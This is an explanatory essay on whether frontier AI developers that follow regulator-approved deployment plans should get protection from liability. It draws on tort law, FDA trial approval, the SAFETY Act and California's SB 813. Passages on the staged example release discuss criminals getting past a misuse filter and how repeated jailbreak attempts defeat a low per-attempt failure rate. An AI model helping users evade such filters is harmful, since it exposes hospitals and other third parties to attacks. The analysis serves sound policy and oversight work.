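# Liability Protection for AI Developers Who Follow Approved Deployment Plans

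## What a conditional safe harbor is, and where the law stands

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. American law already contains many of them. Under a 1998 copyright statute, for instance, a website owes no damages for pirated material its users upload if it promptly removes the material when the copyright owner complains and meets a few other conditions. Some lawmakers and policy groups want a similar rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer would write a deployment plan that sets the tests, safeguards, release stages and stopping rules for a model, and a regulator would approve the plan before release. If the developer followed the plan and the model still hurt somebody, the developer would get some protection from lawsuits or penalties.

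Under a conditional safe harbor, the public gets a deployment plan that someone outside the company has reviewed, but the people the model injures may be owed less. The question is whether advance approval should change what a developer owes those people, and by how much. The size of the change matters because a developer that follows an approved plan would get some credit for it in court even without a new law.

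In an invented case, called the example release, a developer releases a model with strong hacking ability in stages over 90 days. The model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion harm. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital network. What legal options does the hospital have?

### How an injured party sues today

The hospital would turn to tort law, the mostly state-made law of compensation for injuries, and would probably try a negligence claim first. Under California's civil code, people are responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of an AI bill, gives two reasons for such a rule: injured people get some recourse, and everyone else has an incentive to be careful.

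A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognizes. A developer breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, and that standard can be higher than what other developers actually do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tug didn't have one.

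The same reasoning applies to the example release. A 0.2% yearly chance of a $10 billion harm is an expected loss of $20 million a year. Suppose the developer skipped a safeguard that would have cost $3 million a year and halved that chance. The safeguard would have reduced expected harm by $10 million a year, so a jury could well find the developer careless for skipping it.

Causation would probably be harder to prove. The hospital has to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and the developer will answer that the criminal could have used a rival's model. It will also argue that the criminal's deliberate act, rather than the release, caused the harm. Courts do not always accept that defense, especially when the risk of such a crime is what made the carelessness dangerous. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm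 done by third parties if poor security made it possible, and they think AI companies should too. Courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial harm, so a shop that lost a week's sales because the attack disabled its payment system may recover nothing, even from a developer that was plainly careless.

Product liability is the hospital's other main route. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a law school text, takes its basic rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Under that rule, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property, and the plaintiff need not show that the particular seller was careless. For a design defect, though, the plaintiff must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is much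 like proving negligence. U.S. law has also not settled whether an AI model is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, counts software as one.

Strict liability in its purest form requires neither a defect nor carelessness. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In land disputes, where the doctrine developed, most courts now look for unusual and distinctively dangerous uses, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*. Releasing a model that can hack hospitals might qualify as abnormally dangerous, but such a ruling would be new.

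### What following the rules is worth in court

American courts treat safety regulations as minimum standards. A firm that violates one is negligent per se, meaning that the violation itself establishes the breach, but *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* describes a long-standing practice of treating compliance only as evidence in the firm's favor. Section 4 of the Restatement's volume on product liability takes the same approach. Violating a safety regulation makes a product defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is only evidence the jury may weigh. Critics of the tort system had pressed for compliance to count for more, but the Restatement's drafters declined.

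Regulators write rules for a whole industry, often years before an accident, and they usually know less about a product than its maker does. They may never have considered the danger that caused the accident.

In a comment to section 4, however, the drafters accept that a court may sometimes treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the specific design or warning in dispute, and came from a thorough, expert process. A deployment plan could be a good candidate for this treatment, since the regulator would have examined one particular model shortly before its release. If that is right, a developer with a rigorous approval might win some cases without a new statute. A safe harbor would then make the most difference where the approval was cursory or outdated, or missed the danger.

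Pennsylvania takes the opposite approach. In a December 2023 opinion announcing the state supreme court's judgment, Justice Mundy (2023) concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in strict product liability trials.

Under the usual rule, the developer in the example release could show the jury its approved plan, and the hospital could point to the $3 million safeguard that the plan left out. A safe harbor against lawsuits would prevent the hospital from making some or all of that argument.

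### Four kinds of relief

Debates about AI bills often run together four kinds of relief, though each one ties the hands of different people.

| Relief | Who gives up a power | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | The regulator, which lets the model out | Sue as before |
| Relief from government penalties | Regulators and attorneys general, who forgo some fines | Sue as before |
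| Protection from private lawsuits | Injured people, who lose a claim or have to prove more | Ask officials to act, and sue if the protection is only partial |
| Preemption of state rules | State legislatures and attorneys general, and sometimes state courts | Sue, unless the federal law displaces the lawsuit too |

Permission to deploy an AI model does not by itself protect the developer from liability, just as a driver's license does not protect a driver who hits a pedestrian. The Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would give the federal government power to block unsafe models. It would also create a duty of care for AI firms, which could help plaintiffs, depending on who may enforce it.

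Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. Waiving those penalties for a developer that followed its plan would not affect the hospital's negligence suit.

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is harder to separate from protection against lawsuits, because negligence and product liability are themselves mostly state law. A federal statute that displaced state lawsuits without replacing them would amount to immunity, which completely bars a claim whatever the evidence of fault, even if the statute never used the word. The effect of preemption therefore depends on the statute's wording. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal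 AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase plainly covers frontier AI statutes like California's. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary negligence suit, since negligence law isn't aimed at anyone in particular, but defendants would surely argue otherwise.

### The case for the bargain and the case against

Supporters of a safe harbor can point out that the law requires little outside testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026, reports that drafts of both New York's and California's frontier laws included mandatory third-party evaluation, but neither final law did. The federal pre-release testing order of June 2026 is voluntary. If legislators cannot require tests, perhaps they can persuade developers to accept them in exchange for legal certainty. A developer now learns whether its precautions were adequate from a jury, years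 after release, when the jury already knows what harm occurred. An approved plan could settle much of that question beforehand. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents, is a loose precedent. Kierans and colleagues see that kind of cap as a way to get AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying them.

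Opponents answer that the people who would bear the losses never agreed to give developers this certainty. If the example release leads to an attack and the developer has immunity, the hospital and other victims bear up to $10 billion in losses, even if a $3 million safeguard would have prevented the attack. The protection might also make an attack more likely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned that developers, once certified, would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks beyond what certification required. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group with a stake in preserving lawsuits, told the same committee that a safe harbor is unnecessary if the approved standards are good, because a company can already argue in court that meeting them satisfied its duty of care. The group added that if the standards are inadequate, the safe harbor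 strips injured people of claims they should have been able to bring.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No American jurisdiction appears to protect frontier developers who follow an approved deployment plan from private lawsuits. California came closest with SB 813. The bill began in 2025 with a defense for certified models, which was later reduced to a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, meaning the injured party could disprove it. The version that became law on September 9, 2026 has neither, judging by the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verifiers, outside bodies that check a developer's safety practices. Virginia has only ordered a study of such verifiers, according to PRIA, a policy-tracking service. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing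 framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires annual third-party audits of major frontier developers. Under the ordinary rule, a clean audit would count in a lawsuit only as evidence of care.

The most visible liability proposals in Congress, which Democrats will control from January, would make suing easier. The party's plans include bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a leading Democrat on AI policy, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A week earlier, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal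 liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

Any of these proposals may be hard to pass. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, though Democrats could try to attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a safety bill between the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September. Independent testing may have the best prospects, since Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert, told Newsweek in December that there appeared to be support for safety requirements in both parties (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

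Legislators have drafted a different exchange from the safe harbor, one in which developers would get preemption of state laws whether or not a regulator had approved their plans. The June House draft, which Trahan also co-wrote, with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, pairs federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks with the three-year bar on state laws. The Senate draft pairs new federal powers with an override of state AI laws.

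## What a deployment plan contains and how it is approved

No American regulator yet approves deployment plans for AI models, so anyone drafting an approval process would have to adapt one from another field. The closest existing process is the one for clinical trials. A company that wants to give people an untested drug files a written plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), waits while the agency reviews it, and then runs the trial in stages, any of which the FDA can stop.

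### How a drug trial gets permission

The company, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application, or IND. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, the application contains animal and laboratory results, a description of how the sponsor makes the drug, a brochure that warns the trial's doctors about possible risks, a general plan for the year ahead, and a protocol for each study. The protocol states the study's purpose, who may take part, roughly how many patients it will enroll, the maximum dose, and the tests doctors will use to watch for harm.

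Most new drugs go through three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and shows how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrolls up to several thousand and provides the evidence for weighing benefits against risks. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, as long as it fully details whatever is critical to safety. Phase 2 and 3 protocols must cover every aspect of the study, including backup plans for deviations the sponsor can foresee.

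FDA has 30 days to review the application. The IND then takes effect automatically and the sponsor may begin, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial that would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or one whose application has too little information to assess the risks. From Phase 2 on, it can also hold a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives.

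FDA said in guidance to sponsors that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate patient monitoring. Once the agency imposes a hold, its silence no longer allows the trial to proceed. The sponsor must answer every objection and may not restart until it hears from FDA, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline to reply.

Once FDA permits a trial, the sponsor must promptly investigate new safety information, report serious and unexpected reactions, and file a progress report every year. FDA can end the whole program if the sponsor left material information out of the application or ran the trial substantially differently from the protocol.

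An institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in a study, must also approve each trial before it starts and review it while it runs. Under the criteria reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the board has to find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial may produce. It also has to find that the sponsor has minimized those risks, using procedures that do not expose people to unnecessary danger. FDA's hold standard for Phase 1 has no equivalent requirement to minimize risk, so a trial with a tolerable risk and an obvious, inexpensive way to lower it could get past FDA and still be rejected by the board.

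Protocols for larger trials also commit the sponsor to a way of judging the result. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge the drug, such as deaths within a year. The sponsor picks it before seeing any data so that it can't later choose whichever measure came out well. A stopping rule sets the interim result that would end the trial early, such as a large enough gap in deaths between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo. Many large trials give the interim data to an independent committee because the sponsor has a financial stake in the result.

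### Permission without immunity

An IND lets the sponsor give people the drug, but it does not protect the sponsor from liability if its negligence injures them. The sponsor cannot get that protection from the patients either, because 21 CFR 50.20 (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*) prohibits consent forms that have patients waive their legal rights or release the sponsor from liability for negligence.

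The trial rules give sponsors one modest protection. A sponsor that reports a suspected side effect can still deny that the report is an admission that the drug caused it. This removes a reason to keep quiet and does little harm to the patient, who can still prove the cause with other evidence. A deployment plan could treat incident reports the same way without limiting anyone's right to sue.

Unlike patients in an ordinary trial, the hospital in the example release has not agreed to take part. Its position is closer to that of subjects in emergency research, such as people in cardiac arrest who cannot give consent. A sponsor cannot start one of those trials just because FDA has not objected. It needs written authorization, and it must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, tell them about the plan and its risks beforehand, and set up an independent committee to monitor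 the data. An AI safe harbor that took effect because a regulator missed a deadline would give bystanders less protection than FDA gives those patients.

### The example release

In the example release, the developer files its plan 30 days before it wants to start, and the release can't begin until the regulator approves the plan in writing. The filing contains the model's test results, including how well it hacks. It also describes the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a misuse filter, which blocks requests that look like attacks. The release has three stages.

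| Stage | Days | Who can use the model | What the developer hopes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–30 | 200 vetted organizations, such as security firms | Whether the model can do harmful things the tests missed |
| B | 31–90 | 50,000 users | Whether the filter holds up against ordinary users and some hostile ones |
| C | 91 onward | Anyone | How people misuse the model at full scale |

The filter runs on all traffic at every stage, and the developer reports incidents to the regulator within 72 hours, the deadline that CSIS found in New York's frontier AI law. Four findings halt the next stage:

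- a user has broken into someone else's system with the model's help;
- the filter has let traffic through unscreened for more than an hour;
- outside testers have got past the filter in more than 5 of 1,000 scripted attempts;
- the model has shown a hacking ability that the filing did not describe.

FDA has a similar reason for staging trials. Its *IND Application Procedures* gives, as one example of grounds for a hold, a plan to dose all subjects at once when the product could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. AI developers also have some experience with staging. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS links the White House's new interest in pre-release review to that model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

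The developer's plan omits the $3 million safeguard that would have halved the risk. Under FDA's hold standard, the regulator might not have to consider the omission, because it could decide that a 0.2% yearly risk is not unreasonable for a useful model. Under the ethics board's standard, it would have to ask whether the developer could cheaply make the release safer, which the developer plainly could. A jury in a negligence case would ask nearly the same question. If approval is going to replace some of the jury's judgment, the regulator should have to answer the jury's question. Most of the argument over whether a safe harbor is fair could depend on which standard the statute sets.

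### Which commitments an outsider could check

Frontier developers already publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that contain some of the same material as a deployment plan. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry approaches and found four duties in all of them: write a framework, assess a model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. A framework covers a company's general practice, while a deployment plan covers one release of one model, so the plan can include dates and numbers that a framework usually can't.

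Under the company frameworks described in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a company names in advance a level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without more protection. If a model reaches that level, the company adds protection or stops. The main complaint Pistillo found about the early versions was that they were vague. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a chemical weapon. Under a British government test that Pistillo cites, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been met. This test also works well for deployment plans.

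The later frameworks pass that test unevenly. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for hacking if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Testers can run the model against a defended network, although they may disagree about what counts as reasonably defended. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version sets its first hacking threshold where a model gives enough extra help with major cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. No test measures that directly, because someone has to estimate how much harm attackers would have done without the model. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds numerically, as the point where AI help doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. At all three companies, insiders make the final decision.

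Even a clear commitment can fail if the people responsible for it leave. AI Governance Weekly (2026), a newsletter, reported that in July OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, the group behind its framework. An approved plan should therefore name the office that makes each decision and require the developer to tell the regulator if that office is closed.

The example release does fairly well on the British test. Server logs can show how many organizations had access, on which dates, and whether the filter ran. "Vetted" is vaguer, because it could mean a background check or a web form. "Incident" may be the hardest word in the plan to define. Khan (2026) makes a related point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the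 government had no settled definition of a reportable one. A plan could avoid some of this difficulty by listing specific events, such as a confirmed break-in or a stolen copy of the weights, instead of using the word "incident".

### Who declares a trigger met

Anthropic's doubling threshold proved hard to apply in 2026, though it looks like the sort of commitment a regulator could enforce. The company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up that fell short of double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

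In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had based this decision on its forecast for future models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on the behavior of its existing models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

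Anthropic's November decision was also the cautious one, because a company that waits for proof of a dangerous trend may get it too late. Nobody forced Anthropic to act on a forecast. But suppose the threshold had been a stopping rule in an approved plan that protected the company from lawsuits. In August the company could have cited a central estimate below two and continued its release. A person injured in September would have cited the same private report and METR's 1.97 to argue that the trigger had been met all along. The court would have had to decide whether a forecast counts as evidence, which the plan should have settled.

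In the example release, the regulator declares a halting finding, and the developer has to report any result that comes close to a limit. An expected problem is enough to halt the next stage, but only observed results can restart it. This rule will sometimes delay a safe model, but it prevents a developer with a commercial interest in moving on from doing so based on its own optimistic forecasts.

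A regulator would also need to see the unredacted evidence behind a plan, along with a rule about when a court may see it. METR's evaluators had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and could interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but similar redactions in a deployment plan would leave the public, and perhaps an injured hospital, with a conclusion they could not check.

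### Whether a regulator could judge the plan

Two federal bodies now help test frontier models before release, and both depend on developers' cooperation. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The other is the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic spying agency that probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government.

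The NSA's role comes from the White House's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, several agencies build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with the model before they release it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

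The order's thirty-day review period is the same length as FDA's, but the government can do much less when it ends. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance system, and the benchmark is secret, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. The White House finished the wider testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Some secrecy makes sense, since a public hacking benchmark could help attackers and let developers train for the test. But a secret test would be a poor basis for a safe harbor, because neither the hospital nor its lawyers could find out what the developer had passed.

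The reviewers also face few outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors because their income does not depend on the developers. Outsiders may also be unable to see CAISI's test findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing them.

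CAISI also faces limits on money and staff. Khan reads the House discussion draft as implying roughly $100 million a year for the center. She thinks finding people would be harder than getting computing power, because the center competes with companies that pay far more for the same few experts. But there are only about five frontier developers, so she suggests that government staff could do the assessments and that Congress need not create a new industry of private assessors.

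Khan also identifies a weakness in OpenAI's proposal. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The IND process also lets applicants proceed by default, but this works tolerably because FDA can impose a hold on day 29 or at any time afterward. Without that power, an understaffed regulator would end up letting models through when it was busiest. Khan would prefer that a missed deadline bring a limited extension. Anthropic's own June proposal would let the government block or reverse releases that fail testing.

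The government could probably judge one part of the example release's plan now, because the NSA and CAISI can test how well a model hacks. But neither has a published standard for deciding whether a 200-organization first stage is large enough, whether the filter is good enough, or whether the whole release is an acceptable risk, and a developer would want protection for the whole release.

### What the evidence can support

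FDA's reviewers also have better evidence. A Phase 3 trial usually measures something close to what people care about, such as whether patients live longer, and compares patients on the drug with similar patients not taking it. An AI evaluation measures what a model can do in a test. Whether that ability leads to harm depends on who gets the model, what other tools they have, and how well hospitals defend themselves. Khan notes that the field has no agreed evaluation methods, even for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous ability into smaller skills that testers can check one at a time. That would make the tests easier to compare, but regulators still would not learn from them how often attackers succeed.

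Drug trials also miss some reactions, but reviewers can estimate how common a missed reaction might be. If none of *n* patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That upper limit is almost 4% for the 80 people in a large Phase 1 trial and 0.1% for 3,000 patients in Phase 3.

The same rule applies to the misuse filter, up to a point. If the outside testers make 1,000 attempts and never get through, the filter's failure rate on attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. But attackers, unlike patients at risk of a bad reaction, deliberately keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. The plan would have to limit repeated attempts, for example by closing accounts,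 for the testers' result to be very informative.

Staging reveals even less about the risk of the catastrophe itself. Even if the 0.2% yearly risk applied in full from the first day of Stage A, when few people have access, the chance of a $10 billion harm during the first 90 days would be about 0.05%. If the developer had underestimated the risk tenfold, it would be about 0.5%. Stages A and B would almost certainly end without a catastrophe in either case, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from a quiet 90 days about which estimate was right. The stages can reveal smaller problems, such as a working trick for getting past the filter or an ability the tests missed. The 0.2% would still be someone's judgment, and the regulator would be relying partly on it to approve the release.

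## What protection the developer gets

If the 0.2% estimate turns out to be too low, the statute under which the plan was approved determines how much of the resulting harm the developer can be made to pay for. Legislators can choose among at least six kinds of protection, which differ mostly in who has to prove what. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same lawsuit.

Five months after the example release begins, a criminal gets past the misuse filter and uses the model to shut down the hospital network. The attack does $10 billion in damage nationwide, including $200 million for the hospital's ruined equipment and records. The hospital sues for the $200 million plus $100 million in punitive damages, which a court can award to punish especially bad conduct. The developer followed its approved plan throughout, but the plan left out the $3 million safeguard. For simplicity,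 assume that the hospital can prove the model made the attack possible and that a jury would call the omission careless.

### Six kinds of protection, one lawsuit

| Protection | What the developer must prove | What the hospital must prove | The most the hospital can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from fines | To the regulator, that it followed the plan | Carelessness, as today | $300 million |
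| Bar on punitive damages | That it followed the plan | Carelessness, as today | $200 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it followed the plan | Carelessness, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption | $300 million |
| Affirmative defense | That it followed the plan | Carelessness, plus a hole in the developer's proof | Nothing, if the developer's proof holds up |
| Cap of $1 billion for all victims together | That the cap covers the release | Carelessness, as today | $20 million |
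| Immunity | That the statute covers the release | Nothing it could prove would help | Nothing |

Relief from fines does not affect the hospital's lawsuit, and a bar on punitive damages would deny it money it probably would not have won anyway. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and leaving one safeguard out of a plan that a regulator approved is unlikely to meet that standard. Ohio already bars punitive damages against makers of FDA-approved drugs, unless the company hid information from the agency. A bar could matter more for AI, because it would rule out a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. He has argued that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

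How much a rebuttable presumption protects the developer depends on what it takes to rebut it. The hospital already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so a presumption that the developer was careful changes little if ordinary evidence can defeat it. If the hospital needs much stronger evidence, or evidence of something worse than carelessness, the presumption can come close to immunity.

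With an affirmative defense, the developer wins even if the jury thinks it was careless, but it must prove that it met the statute's conditions, and the hospital can demand its internal records to contest the proof. Immunity often ends the case before the hospital can get those records, so people outside the company and the regulator may never find out whether the developer followed the plan.

Whether a damages cap protects developers more than an affirmative defense is debatable. The table ranks the cap higher because a developer can keep it even after a jury finds the developer careless, as nuclear operators can under the Price-Anderson Act. The hospital would prefer the cap, because it would recover $20 million instead of nothing. If the attack had hit only this hospital, its $200 million loss would have fallen under the cap and it could have recovered the full amount. A cap therefore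 protects developers mainly in catastrophes, the cases that worry people most about frontier AI.

### Relief from penalties in Europe and in water law

The clearest AI example of the weakest protection is Article 57(12) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before the system goes on the market, following a plan the two have agreed on. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act. It remains liable under ordinary law for any damage the testing does to other people. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would let the EU's AI Office run a sandbox too, but would not change this rule.

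The waiver is valuable because fines for many breaches of the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Stage A of the example release, with its 200 vetted organizations, would suit a sandbox fairly well. If a criminal got in through one of those organizations, the developer would owe no fine, but the hospital could sue exactly as before. The Act separates fines from liability to victims, which American proposals tend to mix. A regulator that helped write the plan would look unfair if it fined the company for following it, but the hospital had no part in the plan, so the same reasoning doesn't limit its right to sue.

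American water law has a similar rule, and courts have had decades to work out its limits. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant that complies with its discharge permit generally counts as complying with the Act. This "permit shield" protects it from government enforcement and from citizen suits, in which private groups enforce the Act in the government's place. It does not automatically block a neighbor's claim for damages under state law.

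Permits can't list every pollutant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled on a sewage plant in Carroll County, Maryland, that released warm water into a stream called Piney Run. The county's permit set no limit on heat. The court held that the shield can cover a pollutant the permit doesn't list if the holder made the disclosures the Act requires and the agency could reasonably have anticipated the discharge when it issued the permit. The agency knew about the heat, so the county won. In 2014 the same court refused the shield to a coal company that had not told Virginia whether its wastewater contained selenium.

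In the example release, the *Piney Run* test would protect the developer from liability over the $3 million safeguard if its filing showed that the safeguard was missing, because the regulator could have asked for it. The test would not protect the developer if the criminal had used a hacking ability that the filing never mentioned. That seems sensible, since the regulator never got to judge the hacking risk. But the test covers only honest gaps in the filing. If the rule applied to private lawsuits, the regulator's approval would in effect still block the hospital's claim over the missing safeguard, even if the regulator saw that it was missing and failed to think about it.

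The Supreme Court added another limit in 2025, in a case San Francisco brought against the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had written permit terms that made the city responsible for the quality of the water its sewage flowed into, whatever steps the city had taken. The court struck down terms of that kind, partly because they would have made the shield worthless. Deployment plans could have the same problem. If a plan includes a promise that the model will cause no serious harm, the developer has no protection when serious harm occurs, because the harm itself breaks the plan. A developer is protected if the plan lists only steps and it has taken them, even if they don't work.

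### The SAFETY Act

The closest American precedent for protecting a risky but useful technology is the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed as part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. After the September 11 attacks, companies hesitated to sell screening machines and other security products because a single failure could bankrupt them. The Act lets a seller apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and can grant two levels of protection.

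At the first level, designation, the seller must carry the amount of liability insurance the department requires. Its total liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount, and it owes no punitive damages. At the second level, certification, the department also checks that the product performs as intended and is safe to use. The seller then gets a rebuttable presumption that it can use a defense normally reserved for government contractors, which defeats the claim. An injured person can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it gave information to the department, so evidence that the product was badly designed does not help.

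If the developer in the example release had this second level of protection, the hospital could prove the $3 million omission beyond any doubt and still lose. The presumption is technically rebuttable, but only by showing that the developer lied in its filing.

The Act's protection is also limited to acts of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides afterward whether an event was one. In 2017, a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert. MGM, which owned the hotel he fired from, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, asking federal courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because the concert's security contractor held a certification. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, and no court ruled on its argument. An AI law with a similar condition would leave both the developer and the hospital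 unsure of their positions until an official decided whether the condition was met.

The insurance requirement is the part of the Act most worth copying. It guarantees some money for victims and gives an insurer a reason to examine the product. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, also called mandatory insurance for AI companies a decent step because insurers would then have to work out what the risks are.

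### How California's bill lost its shield

Over 18 months, successive versions of California's SB 813 included most of the possible protections. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in March 2025, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a developer could raise an affirmative defense by showing that a certifier had approved the model. The defense covered every claim for injury or property damage except claims of intentional misconduct.

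The developer would have needed only a certificate in force on the day of the injury, without having to prove that it followed any plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff called this "near total immunity", and the bill's wording supports them. They also noted that the bill would have protected whoever used the model as well as the company that built it. In one of their examples, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Several consumer and technology groups gave a worse example, in which an armed drone shoots down an airliner by mistake. The developer would keep its defense even if the certifier had already started to withdraw the certificate.

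In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The presumption was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the hospital's case, an expert's testimony about the $3 million safeguard would probably have been enough. The presumption also concerned only care, so it may have given no protection against a product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective.

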